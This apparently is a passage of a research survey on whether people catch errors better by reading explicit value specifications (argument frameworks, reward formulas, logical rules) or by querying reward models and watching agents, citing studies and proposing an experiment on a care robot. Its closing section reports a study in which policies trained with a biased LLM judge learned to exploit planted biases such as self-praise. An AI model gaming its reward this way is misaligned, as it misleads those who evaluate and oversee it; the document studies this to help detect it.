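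The other control is a learned specification that people can read. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees on comparisons between pairs of behaviours, the same kind of data that neural reward models use. A reward tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation, such as whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50, and gives a score at the end of each branch. The trees had about 20 end points, few enough for a person to read in full.

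Bewley and colleagues tested readable reward trees on three simulated flying tasks, with up to 1,000 comparisons per run. They measured how much performance fell when the agent used the learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the gap between performance with the true reward and random behaviour. The median loss with their better kind of tree was 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks. With neural networks it was never more than about 1.4%. A readable learned reward may therefore contain more mistakes to begin with than a neural network, and an experimenter comparing the two has to allow for this.

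The researchers' reading of one tree suggests that inspection can reveal errors. The tree had 17 end points and included the important altitude limit, but it missed the ideal distance of 20 from another aircraft, since the smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. It also used features that played no part in the true reward. However, the researchers had the true reward printed beside the tree, which made these discrepancies much easier to find than they would be for somebody with only a general idea of what good flying looks like.

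In another readable form, people write the arguments and a program learns only their ranking. *ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex) applied this idea to a simulated football game in which three players try to win the ball from four opponents. An expert supplied 39 arguments, such as "tackle the ball if you are closest to it". The program built a ranking by adding one argument at a time, played a match with the resulting VAF, and adjusted its choices according to how long the players took to win the ball.

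In one version, all arguments of the same type shared a rank. The learned ordering almost matched the expert's. The expert had ranked marking the opponent at the smallest angle equal to marking the nearest opponent, while the program ranked the angle first. Players with the learned ordering won the ball in 8.67 seconds on average, compared with 9.68 seconds with the expert's. On a larger field, where the program had not trained, both groups took about 13.3 seconds.

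ORLA has two limitations for this purpose. It learns from match results rather than human judgments, though an experimenter could have it maximise agreement with human choices. It also can't leave out an argument like A3 by mistake, because a person supplies all the arguments. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents an algorithm that comes closer to learning A3 itself, since it is designed to extract the reasons that make a norm inapplicable in a given context or bring it back into force.

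| Form | Source of the content | Readable | Has arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF | People | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical reward | People | Yes | No |
| VAF ranked by ORLA | People write the arguments, a program ranks them | Yes | Yes |
| Reward tree | Comparisons | Yes | No |
| Neural reward model | Comparisons | Hardly | No |

A readable version derived from a trained neural model, such as a written rubric distilled from a reward model, may not be faithful to that model. Otero and colleagues also tested VAFs that another method had extracted from already trained players. For two of the three players, the extracted VAF chose the same action as the original at least 97% of the time, but for the third it did so only 41% of the time. An error that a reader found in the third VAF might not exist in the player it was supposed to describe.

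### The closest precedent

No published experiment appears to make this comparison directly, although it is hard to be sure. Chaput's group, which has done much of the work on argument-based rewards, is still preparing a first user study. Chaput's January 2026 slides, *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés*, list a goal for a 2027 internship of developing a protocol to evaluate how well non-specialists understand the ethical judgments that AJAR generates. That would test understanding of the argument form only, without a reward model for comparison.

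Software engineers have compared inspection with behaviour since the 1970s, because a programmer can look for faults either by reading a program or by running it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, report one of the most careful of these experiments, which appeared as a journal article in 1987. They recruited 42 students and 32 professional programmers. The four programs ranged from 145 to 365 lines and had 34 known faults between them. Participants used three techniques:

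- In *code reading*, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into an account of the whole, and compared it with the program's specification.
- In *functional testing*, they chose inputs on the basis of the specification, without seeing the code, and checked the results.
- In *structural testing*, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run. Only then did they receive the specification and check the results against it.

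Each person used a different technique on each of three programs. Basili and Selby varied which technique went with which program, so that an easy program or a talented participant could not favour one technique. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day, which prevented people from hearing about its faults beforehand.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
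|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

The professionals found the most faults by reading, and found them faster, at 3.33 faults an hour compared with about 1.8 for either functional or structural testing. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse. The differences in the second student group were not statistically significant. So reading code can match or beat testing it, but the advantage depends on who is reading. It may also depend on how they read. Basili and Selby note that an earlier experiment by Hetzel found code reading inferior to functional testing, but used a different reading method.

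The experiment also separated two ways testing can fail. The testers' inputs exposed 68% of the faults, and the testers noticed about 70% of those. Someone watching a care robot can similarly miss an error because no confused patient refuses a dose while the person is watching, or because one does and the robot's failure to call looks normal. An experimenter should record which happened, since more varied situations would help only with the first.

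Different techniques also found different faults. Readers found about 47% of the faults in how parts of a program fit together, compared with 31% for functional testers, while functional testers found 67% of the faults in the order of operations, compared with 43% for readers. Readers found nearly as many omissions as functional testers did (56% versus 61%), but everyone eventually had a written specification that said what the program should do. Reviewers of an agent's values rarely have a document that mentions the missing consideration, so they would probably find a smaller share of omissions by reading.

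Basili and Selby varied only the method of finding faults. Everyone examined the same programs, with the faults in the same form. All the programs had faults, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Asking reviewers which form they find clearer may not show which one helps them catch more errors, since the professionals thought functional testing was the most effective technique although they had found more faults by reading.

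### Building a matched pair

An experiment that compares reading a program with running it can use the same program for both. But arguments and a reward model are different objects, so the experimenter has to build them to agree. The following procedure does this by using the arguments to train the reward model.

1. Fix the intention. List the situations it covers and the right action in each. For the care robot, the patient may be lucid or confused, the refusal polite or curt, and the missed dose more or less dangerous, and the patient's chart may or may not record dementia.
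2. Write the arguments and the value ordering, and check that they lead to the right action in every kind of situation on the list.
3. Draw several thousand situations at random. In each, compare calling with not calling and label the action that the accepted arguments support as the preferred one.
4. Train a reward model on four fifths of these labelled pairs.
5. On the remaining fifth, measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the action that the arguments support.

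Labels from a known standard are common in research on reward learning, and Bewley and colleagues used them throughout. Each comparison here must be between two actions in the same situation, because the arguments imply that the robot should call for a confused patient and leave a lucid one alone, but not that one of these good decisions is better than the other.

If the labels always favor the preferred action, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the gap can grow without limit. The experimenter can avoid this by having the labels favor that action only 95% of the time, which puts the lowest loss at a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. This also makes the labels more like those of human raters, who sometimes choose carelessly.

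The comparison should measure agreement separately for each kind of situation. Suppose that only 5% of the patients in the test set are confused. A reward model that always scores "not calling" above "calling" would agree with the arguments 95% of the time, yet it would have the same error that results from deleting A3. If the test set had equal numbers of lucid and confused patients, the model would agree 50% of the time.

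Even good agreement on pairs doesn't guarantee that agents will behave alike, as *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) shows. The experiment combined argumentation with a neural reward model to teach an agent to navigate a maze. The paper's title is misleading, because an "argument" here is a path through the maze. Two paths attack each other if they are ever more than 0.2 apart at the same step, in a maze 1 unit wide. One hundred random paths produced 4,115 conflicting pairs. The method groups similar paths, uses a person's choices to rank the groups, and gives each path its group's rank. This turned 100 human choices into 4,115 training labels.

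The extra labels raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 0.798 to 0.847. Without them, the model had learned to reward moving down near the starting point, and the agent went down. With 200 human choices, accuracy was almost the same with the extra labels (0.893) as without them (0.896), but after 15 minutes of training, the agent with the extra labels finished about 0.50 from the goal on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other finished about 0.93 away. Distance is a rough measure in a maze, where the right route may lead away from the goal for a while, but Ward and colleagues also judged that the extra labels had improved the agent's policy. When the whole process was repeated in cycles, however, the version with extra labels did worse.

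This method could reduce the number of human choices needed to train a reward model. It can't provide the explicit half of a matched pair, because a path comes with no stated reason for taking it or value that it promotes, and the method produces an ordinary neural network. The maze results also suggest adding a sixth step to the procedure, which is to train an agent on each specification and check that the two agents make the same decisions.

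### Planting the same error twice

Once the sound pair agrees, the experimenter edits the arguments to introduce an error. The experimenter then uses the faulty arguments to relabel the same training situations, and trains a second reward model on the new labels, starting from the same initial weights as the first. Apart from chance variation in the labelling, the two reward models differ only because of the error.

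Suppose the test set has 500 lucid and 500 confused patients, that half of each group refuse politely, and that the charts of 200 of the confused patients record dementia. The five kinds of error would change these decisions:

| Planted error | Decisions that change | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A3 deleted | All confused patients: no call | 500 |
| A3 labelled "safety" | All confused patients: no call | 500 |
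| Safety ranked above autonomy | All lucid patients: call | 500 |
| Extra argument against calling after a polite refusal | Confused patients who refuse politely: no call | 250 |
| A3 limited to recorded dementia | Confused patients without the diagnosis: no call | 300 |

The first two errors change the same decisions, so they would produce the same labels and, in effect, the same reward model. To plant them separately, the experimenter has to vary how often each action wins. With the deletion, confusion has no influence, so not calling wins 95% of the time for lucid and confused patients alike. With the wrong label, not calling might win 95% of the time for lucid patients but only 70% for confused ones, falling further as the missed dose becomes more dangerous, but never below 50%. The gap in scores for a typical confused patient then shrinks from about 2.94 to 0.85. Confusion counts as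 a medical risk, but too weakly to change the decision.

The experimenter next checks that the error had the same effect in both forms, by comparing the decisions of the sound and faulty versions of each. If the extra argument about polite refusals changes 250 decisions in the text, and the faulty reward model changes 240 of these and 15 others, then 240 of the 265 changed decisions are common to both forms, an overlap of about 91%. The experimenter should choose the minimum acceptable overlap beforehand and retrain any model that falls below it. Choosing the minimum afterwards would make it easy to keep the pairs that happen to favour one form.

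A few wrong labels may not be enough to plant an error. Bewley and colleagues found that trees and neural networks tolerated random errors in about 20% of labels before performance dropped much. If the experimenter relabels one in ten confused patients at random, the reward model will probably still learn the intended rule. It is better to relabel every case that the error affects.

Omissions can also arise because the data contain no relevant cases. Bewley and colleagues suggest this may be why their tree missed the ideal distance. An experimenter could reproduce such a gap by removing all confused patients from the training data. Reward models can realistically fail this way, but the method is poorly suited to building a matched pair. The model's scores for confused patients would depend on how it happened to generalise, so the experimenter couldn't choose the error in advance.

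Planting an error can also leave traces in the text. If the arguments are numbered A1, A2, A4, readers can see that one is missing, so the experimenter should renumber them and tidy the wording.

### Reviewers, decoys and natural errors

The experimenter randomly assigns forms and methods to reviewers. Reviewers who have read A3 will think of confused patients when they query a reward model, so no one should see the same specification in both forms. Basili and Selby's rotation can solve this if the experimenter builds matched pairs for several unrelated tasks. A reviewer might read the arguments for the care robot, query the reward model for a household energy agent, and watch a delivery robot, while other reviewers get different combinations. With enough reviewers, it is simpler to give each person only one form and one method.

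All reviewers need the same description of what the specification is for, and the wording of that description could easily decide the result. If it mentions that confused patients need special treatment, reviewers can find a missing A3 just by checking for it. If it leaves out the care home's priorities, reviewers will report their own disagreements with the home as errors. A reasonable description would state that the home puts autonomy before safety and wants to respect its patients' real choices, and leave reviewers to think of the exceptions.

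Reviewers will inevitably know whether they are looking at arguments or scores, but they should not know which form the experimenter expects to do better, how many of the specifications are faulty, or what kinds of error to expect. The people who run the sessions should not know which specifications are faulty, because they might accidentally give hints. The written reports then go to judges who can't tell which form each one describes, as in the scoring rules above.

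Some of the specifications must be sound, so that the experimenter can measure false alarms. The best of these decoys contain a harmless change, such as labelling A3 "fact" or doubling all the scores of a reward model. Without such changes, only the faulty specifications would have been edited and retrained, and reviewers might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of errors.

Planted errors allow a clean comparison, but because the experimenter chooses them, they may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes people really make. In Basili and Selby's experiment, two of the four programs contained only faults made during development, 19 in all, and the other two mixed such faults with planted ones. A study of value specifications could also collect real errors by giving two teams the same description and asking one to write arguments and the other to choose between pairs of actions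 to train a reward model. A panel would then identify the errors in each result.

The two teams would probably make different mistakes and different numbers of them, so these natural errors would not be matched. The experimenter should therefore report how many errors remain after review as well as the share that reviewers catch. If the arguments begin with ten errors and reviewers catch 60%, four remain. If the reward model begins with five and reviewers catch 40%, three remain. Reviewers would have caught a larger share of the errors in the arguments, but the robot that learned from the reward model would start work with fewer errors.

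## Errors found by reading explicit specifications

Nobody appears to have measured how often people catch errors by reading a VAF. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people checking other written specifications, such as logical rules for a robot, formal descriptions of programs and reward formulas, and from experiments on how people judge arguments. The results vary widely. In one study, readers did slightly worse than they would have by approving everything. In another, a reader found errors that every automatic test had missed.

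### Logical rules for a simulated game

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must happen over time. In signal temporal logic, for example, $G_{[0,10]}(d>2)$ means that the distance $d$ stays above 2 throughout the first ten time steps, and $F_{[0,10]}(d<1)$ means that it is below 1 at some point in that period. Every symbol has a fixed meaning, so researchers often describe such rules as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that make this claim and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

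They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plan that obeyed them would lose, or no plan could obey them. They earned money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

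Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. The average participant scored slightly lower. The score somewhat understates detection, because participants who noticed that the rules were faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault got no credit. Even so, participants clearly tended to approve. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, with a large effect size (0.82 standard deviations), and wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss (1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a single losing plan makes the rules faulty.

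Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when right than when wrong. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better than the others but were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The rules were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols each.

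Teaching did not clearly help either. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) compared groups given no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

A VAF is like these rules in that each part is easy to read, but errors often lie in how the parts combine. Someone can agree with every argument about the care robot and still not know which ones the robot will accept. But the task in the game was harder because rules in temporal logic permit many plans, all of which the reader has to consider, while a VAF usually gives one accepted set for each situation and ordering. Arguments also come with reasons in ordinary language, which a nurse could dispute without any training in logic.

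The 45% figure is therefore a poor forecast for arguments. The tendency to approve seems more likely to carry over to them, since Siu and colleagues report that earlier research found it in people checking specifications written in Z, another formal language. They also reanalysed data on people who already knew temporal logic and had to say whether a single course of events satisfied a formula. These people did better overall but had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

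Judging one course of events at a time is still much easier than judging a whole set of rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that relies on this. Users only label example behaviours as acceptable or not, and a program discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. People teach reward models in a similar way, but here the result is a formula.

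### How people judge arguments

The only evidence on VAFs themselves comes from *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, which reports four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory. The experimenters asked the students which arguments they accepted and compared the answers with two kinds of prediction. One applied the VAF definitions to each student's own opinions about attacks, values and priorities. The other ignored attacks and assumed that people accept the arguments that promote the value they think most important.

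| Experiment | Students | Case | Correct predictions from the VAF | Correct predictions from values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Taking another diabetic's insulin | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 62 | The same | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 56 | Evidence obtained illegally | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 74 | Two pieces of evidence, one obtained illegally | about 35% | 64% to 77% |

The first two experiments don't show that people ignore attacks, because the difference in the first is within the margin of error and the VAF predicted better in the second. The third gives stronger evidence that they do. Argument A was that a suspect should be convicted because the evidence shows he committed the crime. Argument B was that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used to convict him. Most students understood the structure, since 70% agreed that B attacks A and only 18% said that A attacks B.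 Nothing attacks B, so under the VAF definitions every audience should accept it. Yet 45% of the students accepted only A, 27% accepted only B, and 14% accepted both. Of nine students who ranked evidence above legality and agreed about which value each argument promoted, eight accepted only A.

The fourth experiment used a chain of three arguments, and nothing attacked the last one. About two thirds of the students who ranked evidence above legality rejected that last argument because it promoted legality. The VAF never predicted a student's exact choice, but that is a harsh test, since it always predicted two arguments and most students seem to have picked one. For the 35% in the table, a prediction is correct if the student chose either of the two.

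These students were giving their own opinions, not looking for mistakes in someone else's specification, but the results still suggest which errors a reader would miss. A reviewer of the care robot who accepts whatever promotes the top-ranked value would, with autonomy ranked first, accept both A2 and A3 and expect the robot not to call a clinician for a confused patient. This misreads the intended specification, under which A3 defeats A2 and the robot calls. The reviewer would expect the same behavior if A3 were missing or labeled "safety", so they couldn't tell the sound version from either faulty one and would have a sensitivity of zero for those two errors. But reversing the value ordering would change the reviewer's expectation. An experiment on real reviewers should test whether wrong priorities are easier to catch than wrong labels and missing attacks.

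Wrong labels may also be hard to notice because people disagree about the right ones. In the insulin case, Bench-Capon assigns the argument that the woman may take the insulin if she replaces it afterwards to the value of property. Only one of the 64 students in the first experiment chose property alone, while 38% chose life, 31% chose both values and 30% chose neither. The way the experimenters asked also mattered. In the first experiment, 11% of students assigned the argument that she need not replace the insulin if she is poor to life alone. In the second, which used a different answer sheet, 69% did. Attacks can be just as debatable. Bench-Capon drew the attacks in the insulin case as a chain in one paper and included a three-argument cycle in another.

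More encouragingly, 19 of the 62 students in the second experiment responded with arguments or comments when asked to write down any important argument that was missing. Eleven of these opposed the claim that a poor person need not replace the insulin. Several students pointed out that Carla's own life would be at risk if she came home and found none. There was no answer key, so this is not a detection rate, but it shows that some people can supply a missing consideration when asked. The same question might lead a reviewer to think of confused patients. An experimenter who asks it of people reading arguments should also ask it of people querying a reward model.

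### Checks a program can run on a VAF

If readers neglect attacks, a program can work out the consequences for them. A VAF has a finite number of arguments and values, so the program can compute the accepted arguments for every situation and every ordering of the values. Six values have 720 possible orderings and ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, so a computer would have to check 737,280 combinations, which is manageable. Temporal logic is less convenient to check. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) says it is still an important open problem to check efficiently whether a set of such requirements is consistent.

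One useful check is for cycles of attack among arguments for a single value, which can leave no argument accepted or produce two rival accepted sets. A second lists arguments that the agent never accepts. A third lists pairs of arguments that the agent accepts together although one attacks the other, and a fourth finds decisions that would change under a different ordering. None of the care robot's specifications contains a single-value cycle, but the other three checks give different results for the sound version and the five versions with planted errors.

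| Specification | Never accepted under its own ordering | Accepted together despite an attack | Confused patients whose treatment depends on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | None | None | None |
| A3 deleted | A1 | None | All |
| A3 labelled "safety" | A1 | A2 and A3 | All |
| Safety ranked above autonomy | A2 | None | None |
| Extra argument against calling after a polite refusal | None | None | Those who refuse politely |
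| A3 limited to recorded dementia | None | None | Those without the diagnosis |

Listing the arguments that are never accepted reveals three of the five errors. If A3 is deleted or wrongly labelled, the robot never calls anyone, so it never accepts the argument for calling. If the ordering is reversed, it always calls, so it never accepts the argument for respecting a refusal. These results suggest an error because whoever wrote the arguments probably expected the robot to accept them sometimes. But a home could include an argument just to record that it had considered and rejected it, and the check would then raise a false alarm. In a larger specification, the check could also miss an error if an argument is accepted in some unimportant case but fails where it matters.

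The robot accepts both an argument and its attacker only when the label is wrong. Reviewers would probably find this odd, since the students in the third experiment rarely accepted both. The VAF definitions allow it, so the program can only issue a warning.

The last column distinguishes four of the errors from the intended specification, but only for a reviewer who knows what to expect. The program can report that politeness affects the treatment of confused patients, but the reviewer has to recognize that politeness should be irrelevant. Because the reviewer no longer has to trace a chain of attacks, they can concentrate on whether the result is right.

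The program cannot find some errors. If nobody thought of confusion when writing the arguments, A3 is missing, and "confused" is probably also missing from the list of conditions that the program varies. The program would then have no row for confused patients and would report that the robot never calls. A home that had only lucid patients in mind might be quite happy with that result. The program also cannot detect a reversed ordering. It can show what the robot would do under both orderings, but only the people responsible know which one they intended.

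### Formal descriptions of programs

Stronger evidence for reading comes from software. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to translate programming problems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each translation has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs; a postcondition, which defines a correct answer; a second version of the postcondition that a computer can run on test cases; and a program that solves the problem. The researchers kept a translation only if it passed its tests and AI judges approved it.

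One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then reviewed 300 of these translations against the original descriptions. The reviewer followed a fixed set of questions, such as whether the postcondition included every condition in the description. To record an error, the reviewer had to give a test case that exposed it, explain it in writing, and produce a corrected file that passed the tests. The reviewer found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed an error in one more, for a total of 22 of 300 (7.3%). Of the 23 faulty components, 13 were preconditions or postconditions and 10 were programs.

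All of these errors had already survived testing, so reading a formal specification can catch mistakes that test cases miss.

Wang and colleagues also compared reading with a machine proof that the two versions of the postcondition always agree. Of 14 specification errors in the 300 problems, reading alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found three. The proof had succeeded for the nine that only reading found because both versions contained the same mistake. Similarly, a program that checks a VAF can show that the parts fit together but not that they express what somebody wanted.

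One of the two errors that the reviewer missed is instructive. The postcondition seemed to require that for every position $i$ below $n$, A holds exactly when B does. Lean grouped the symbols differently:

$$\forall i,\ (i<n \rightarrow A) \leftrightarrow B.$$

With this grouping, the condition rejected every possible answer, although the text looked right. The wrong label on A3 is a similar mistake. Each part reads sensibly, but a rule about how the parts combine causes the problem.

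The study can't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors remain. The only evidence is that the reviewer caught three of the five errors that proof attempts exposed, and five errors are too few to conclude much. The study also had just one reviewer, who knew the language well and had helped develop the system. The greatest advantage over the capture-the-flag study was probably that the reviewer had an English description of each problem and could compare the specification with it line by line.

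A second review shows how much such a description can help reviewers find omissions. Two experts examined 100 specifications that Wang and colleagues' trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They did not know which model had written each one or how it had done in testing. They found ten errors, and agreed on all 20 specifications that both examined. Every error was a missing restriction on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer would fit in a 32-bit number. Random tests had missed these errors because they rarely reached the boundary of the missing restriction. The experts could find them because the description listed the restrictions. A reviewer looking for the missing A3 would not normally have such a list.

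### AI reviewers

The AI judges in this study had already reviewed the written specifications, so the errors that people found afterwards were ones the judges had missed. Attempts to prove that the two postconditions agreed exposed faulty statements in 31 of the 3,037 problems, and all 31 had passed the tests and the judges. That is only 1%, but these proofs can't detect a mistake that both versions share. Human reviewers found errors in 7% of one set of approved problems and 10% of another, though the 7% includes faulty programs as well as faulty specifications.

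None of this shows what share of errors the judges catch, since Wang and colleagues don't report how many faulty specifications the judges rejected correctly. The judges did object to things that tests had passed. One rejected 19.6% of programs that passed every test case, since small test inputs don't reveal that a program is too slow or never finishes. It is unclear how many of these objections were correct.

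The judges' instructions explain at least some of the misses. The judge of the postcondition was told to leave input restrictions to another component, but no judge compared that component with the restrictions in the problem description. All ten errors in the second review were in that component. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did the judging, might have caught them with better instructions, and a stronger model might also have caught them.

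The comparison of arguments and reward models can also include an AI reviewer as a separate condition. It should get the same description of the robot's purpose as human reviewers, and the same mix of sound and faulty specifications. Values such as autonomy are vaguer than the requirements of a programming problem, and the three language models that judged compliance with OpenAI's specification often disagreed about what its principles meant. It would therefore be wise to use several models and report their false alarms separately.

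### Hand-written reward formulas

Hand-written rewards show how well people do with a specification that is explicit but contains no arguments. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks for such formulas. Four of them identify definite problems:

- The reward encourages a particular way of behaving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, without a safeguard against changing which behaviour is best overall.
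- It ranks two outcomes differently from how people would.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- Trained agents have found a loophole in it.

The other four are warning signs. The reward may leave out something important, count the same thing twice, or have been designed by trial and error, or the published description of the task may be incomplete.

The researchers applied these checks to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

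The check on risk compares staying parked with a gamble. If $G$ is the total reward for a journey, the reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when the probability $p$ of a successful trip satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose that success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The equation gives $p = 5/6$, so an agent with this reward would rather drive than stay parked as long as it crashed on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues converted the results for the nine published rewards into kilometres per crash. Under the strictest of them, an agent would still rather drive than stay parked if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

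These rewards were already in print, so their designers' ability to read the formulas had not been enough to prevent the errors. Outside readers had less information, since only one of the ten publications described its task completely. A calculation on two test cases exposed the preference for crashing, and a tester can do the same with a neural reward model. The result is therefore good evidence that inspection finds errors, but not that errors are easier to find in readable specifications.

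People can misjudge even a very short formula that they wrote themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning wrote rewards for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. 53% of the participants wrote rewards that failed to express the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

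One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, because the agent adds up its rewards over time. If it stays by the water, it can keep collecting 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. If it goes to the food, it may get thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step. The reward looks reasonable as a ranking of how good each state is, and most participants (83%) judged the states one by one in this way. Only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

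Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same game to test how well practitioners choose between two such rewards. The 11 participants had videos of 12 sample runs and a ranking of them that represented an expert's preferences. When they had only the ranked runs and the two formulas, they chose the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. More than half did no better than chance, although three chose correctly every time.

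In the other conditions, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. The score, which Muslimani and colleagues call the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of runs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count pairs that are tied in the reward's ranking only or in the expert's only. For example, four runs make six pairs, and if the two rankings agree on five of these with no ties, the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. With this score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and with an additional chart comparing the rankings, 95% of the time.

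The sample was small, and the study did not count the time the expert needs to produce the ranking. But the improvement was large, and it did not depend on being able to read the formula, because the same score works for a neural reward model. If reviewers of written arguments get a tool like this, reviewers of reward models should get it too, because otherwise the experiment would measure the benefit of the tool.

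People can do much better when the question is simpler. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, either a list of goals or a table of rewards for a robot, and asked which of three videos showed how the robot would behave. They answered correctly 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. The tasks were easy enough that a real difference might not have shown up. Participants nevertheless strongly preferred goals, and 87% found it easier to predict behaviour from them. As with the three formats for temporal logic, the form people preferred did not make them noticeably more accurate.

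Predicting what a robot will do in one situation is a different task from deciding whether its specification contains an error. An experiment on the care robot could test both by having reviewers predict, before they give a verdict, whether the robot will call for a few particular patients, including a confused one. A reviewer who approves a specification without A3 after predicting a call for the confused patient has misread the arguments. A reviewer who approves it after correctly predicting no call has understood the specification but not recognised the result as an error, so a clearer notation would not have helped.

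## Errors found by watching behaviour

Someone who watches an agent can catch an error in its values without ever seeing the specification, but only if three steps succeed in turn. The agent's policy has to exploit the error, meaning that the agent behaves differently because of it. An observer has to flag the behaviour as wrong. Somebody then has to trace it to the specification, since faulty grounding or unfinished training could have produced the same behaviour. If $E$, $F$ and $T$ stand for exploiting, flagging and tracing, the chance of a catch is

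$$P(\text{catch}) = P(E)\times P(F\mid E)\times P(T\mid E,F).$$

Each probability applies only to the errors that passed the previous step, so watching can miss many errors even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, watching catches 51% of errors. The software testers in Basili and Selby's study, who had to get through only the first two steps, found just under half of the faults.

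### Errors that the agent never exploits

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a reward and recorded when a policy began to exploit them. In the kind of training they studied, a language model acts as a judge and scores each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer has some irrelevant feature:

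$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha$, the size of the bonus, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers tried four features on two tasks, with one planted bias in each run. They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

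| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Never |

In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bias, so watching its behaviour would not have revealed the error, even though it was in the reward throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was so rare in those tasks that the model hardly ever came across it, and that the model might have exploited the bias with much longer training. A developer who concluded from such a run that the judge was sound could use it to train the next model and find that this one does exploit the bias.

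Exploitation started sooner when the feature had accompanied good work more often early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if answers that do the task well are more likely to have the feature and below 1 if they are less likely to. In health advice, phrases of blessing had a ratio of 1.02 and exploitation began at step 68, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and exploitation began at step 460. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't contribute to its success. The errors that appear first may therefore be hard for observers to notice, because they occur in good answers and look harmless.

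Exploitation also lowered the model's performance before anyone could have learned from it. On a health advice benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

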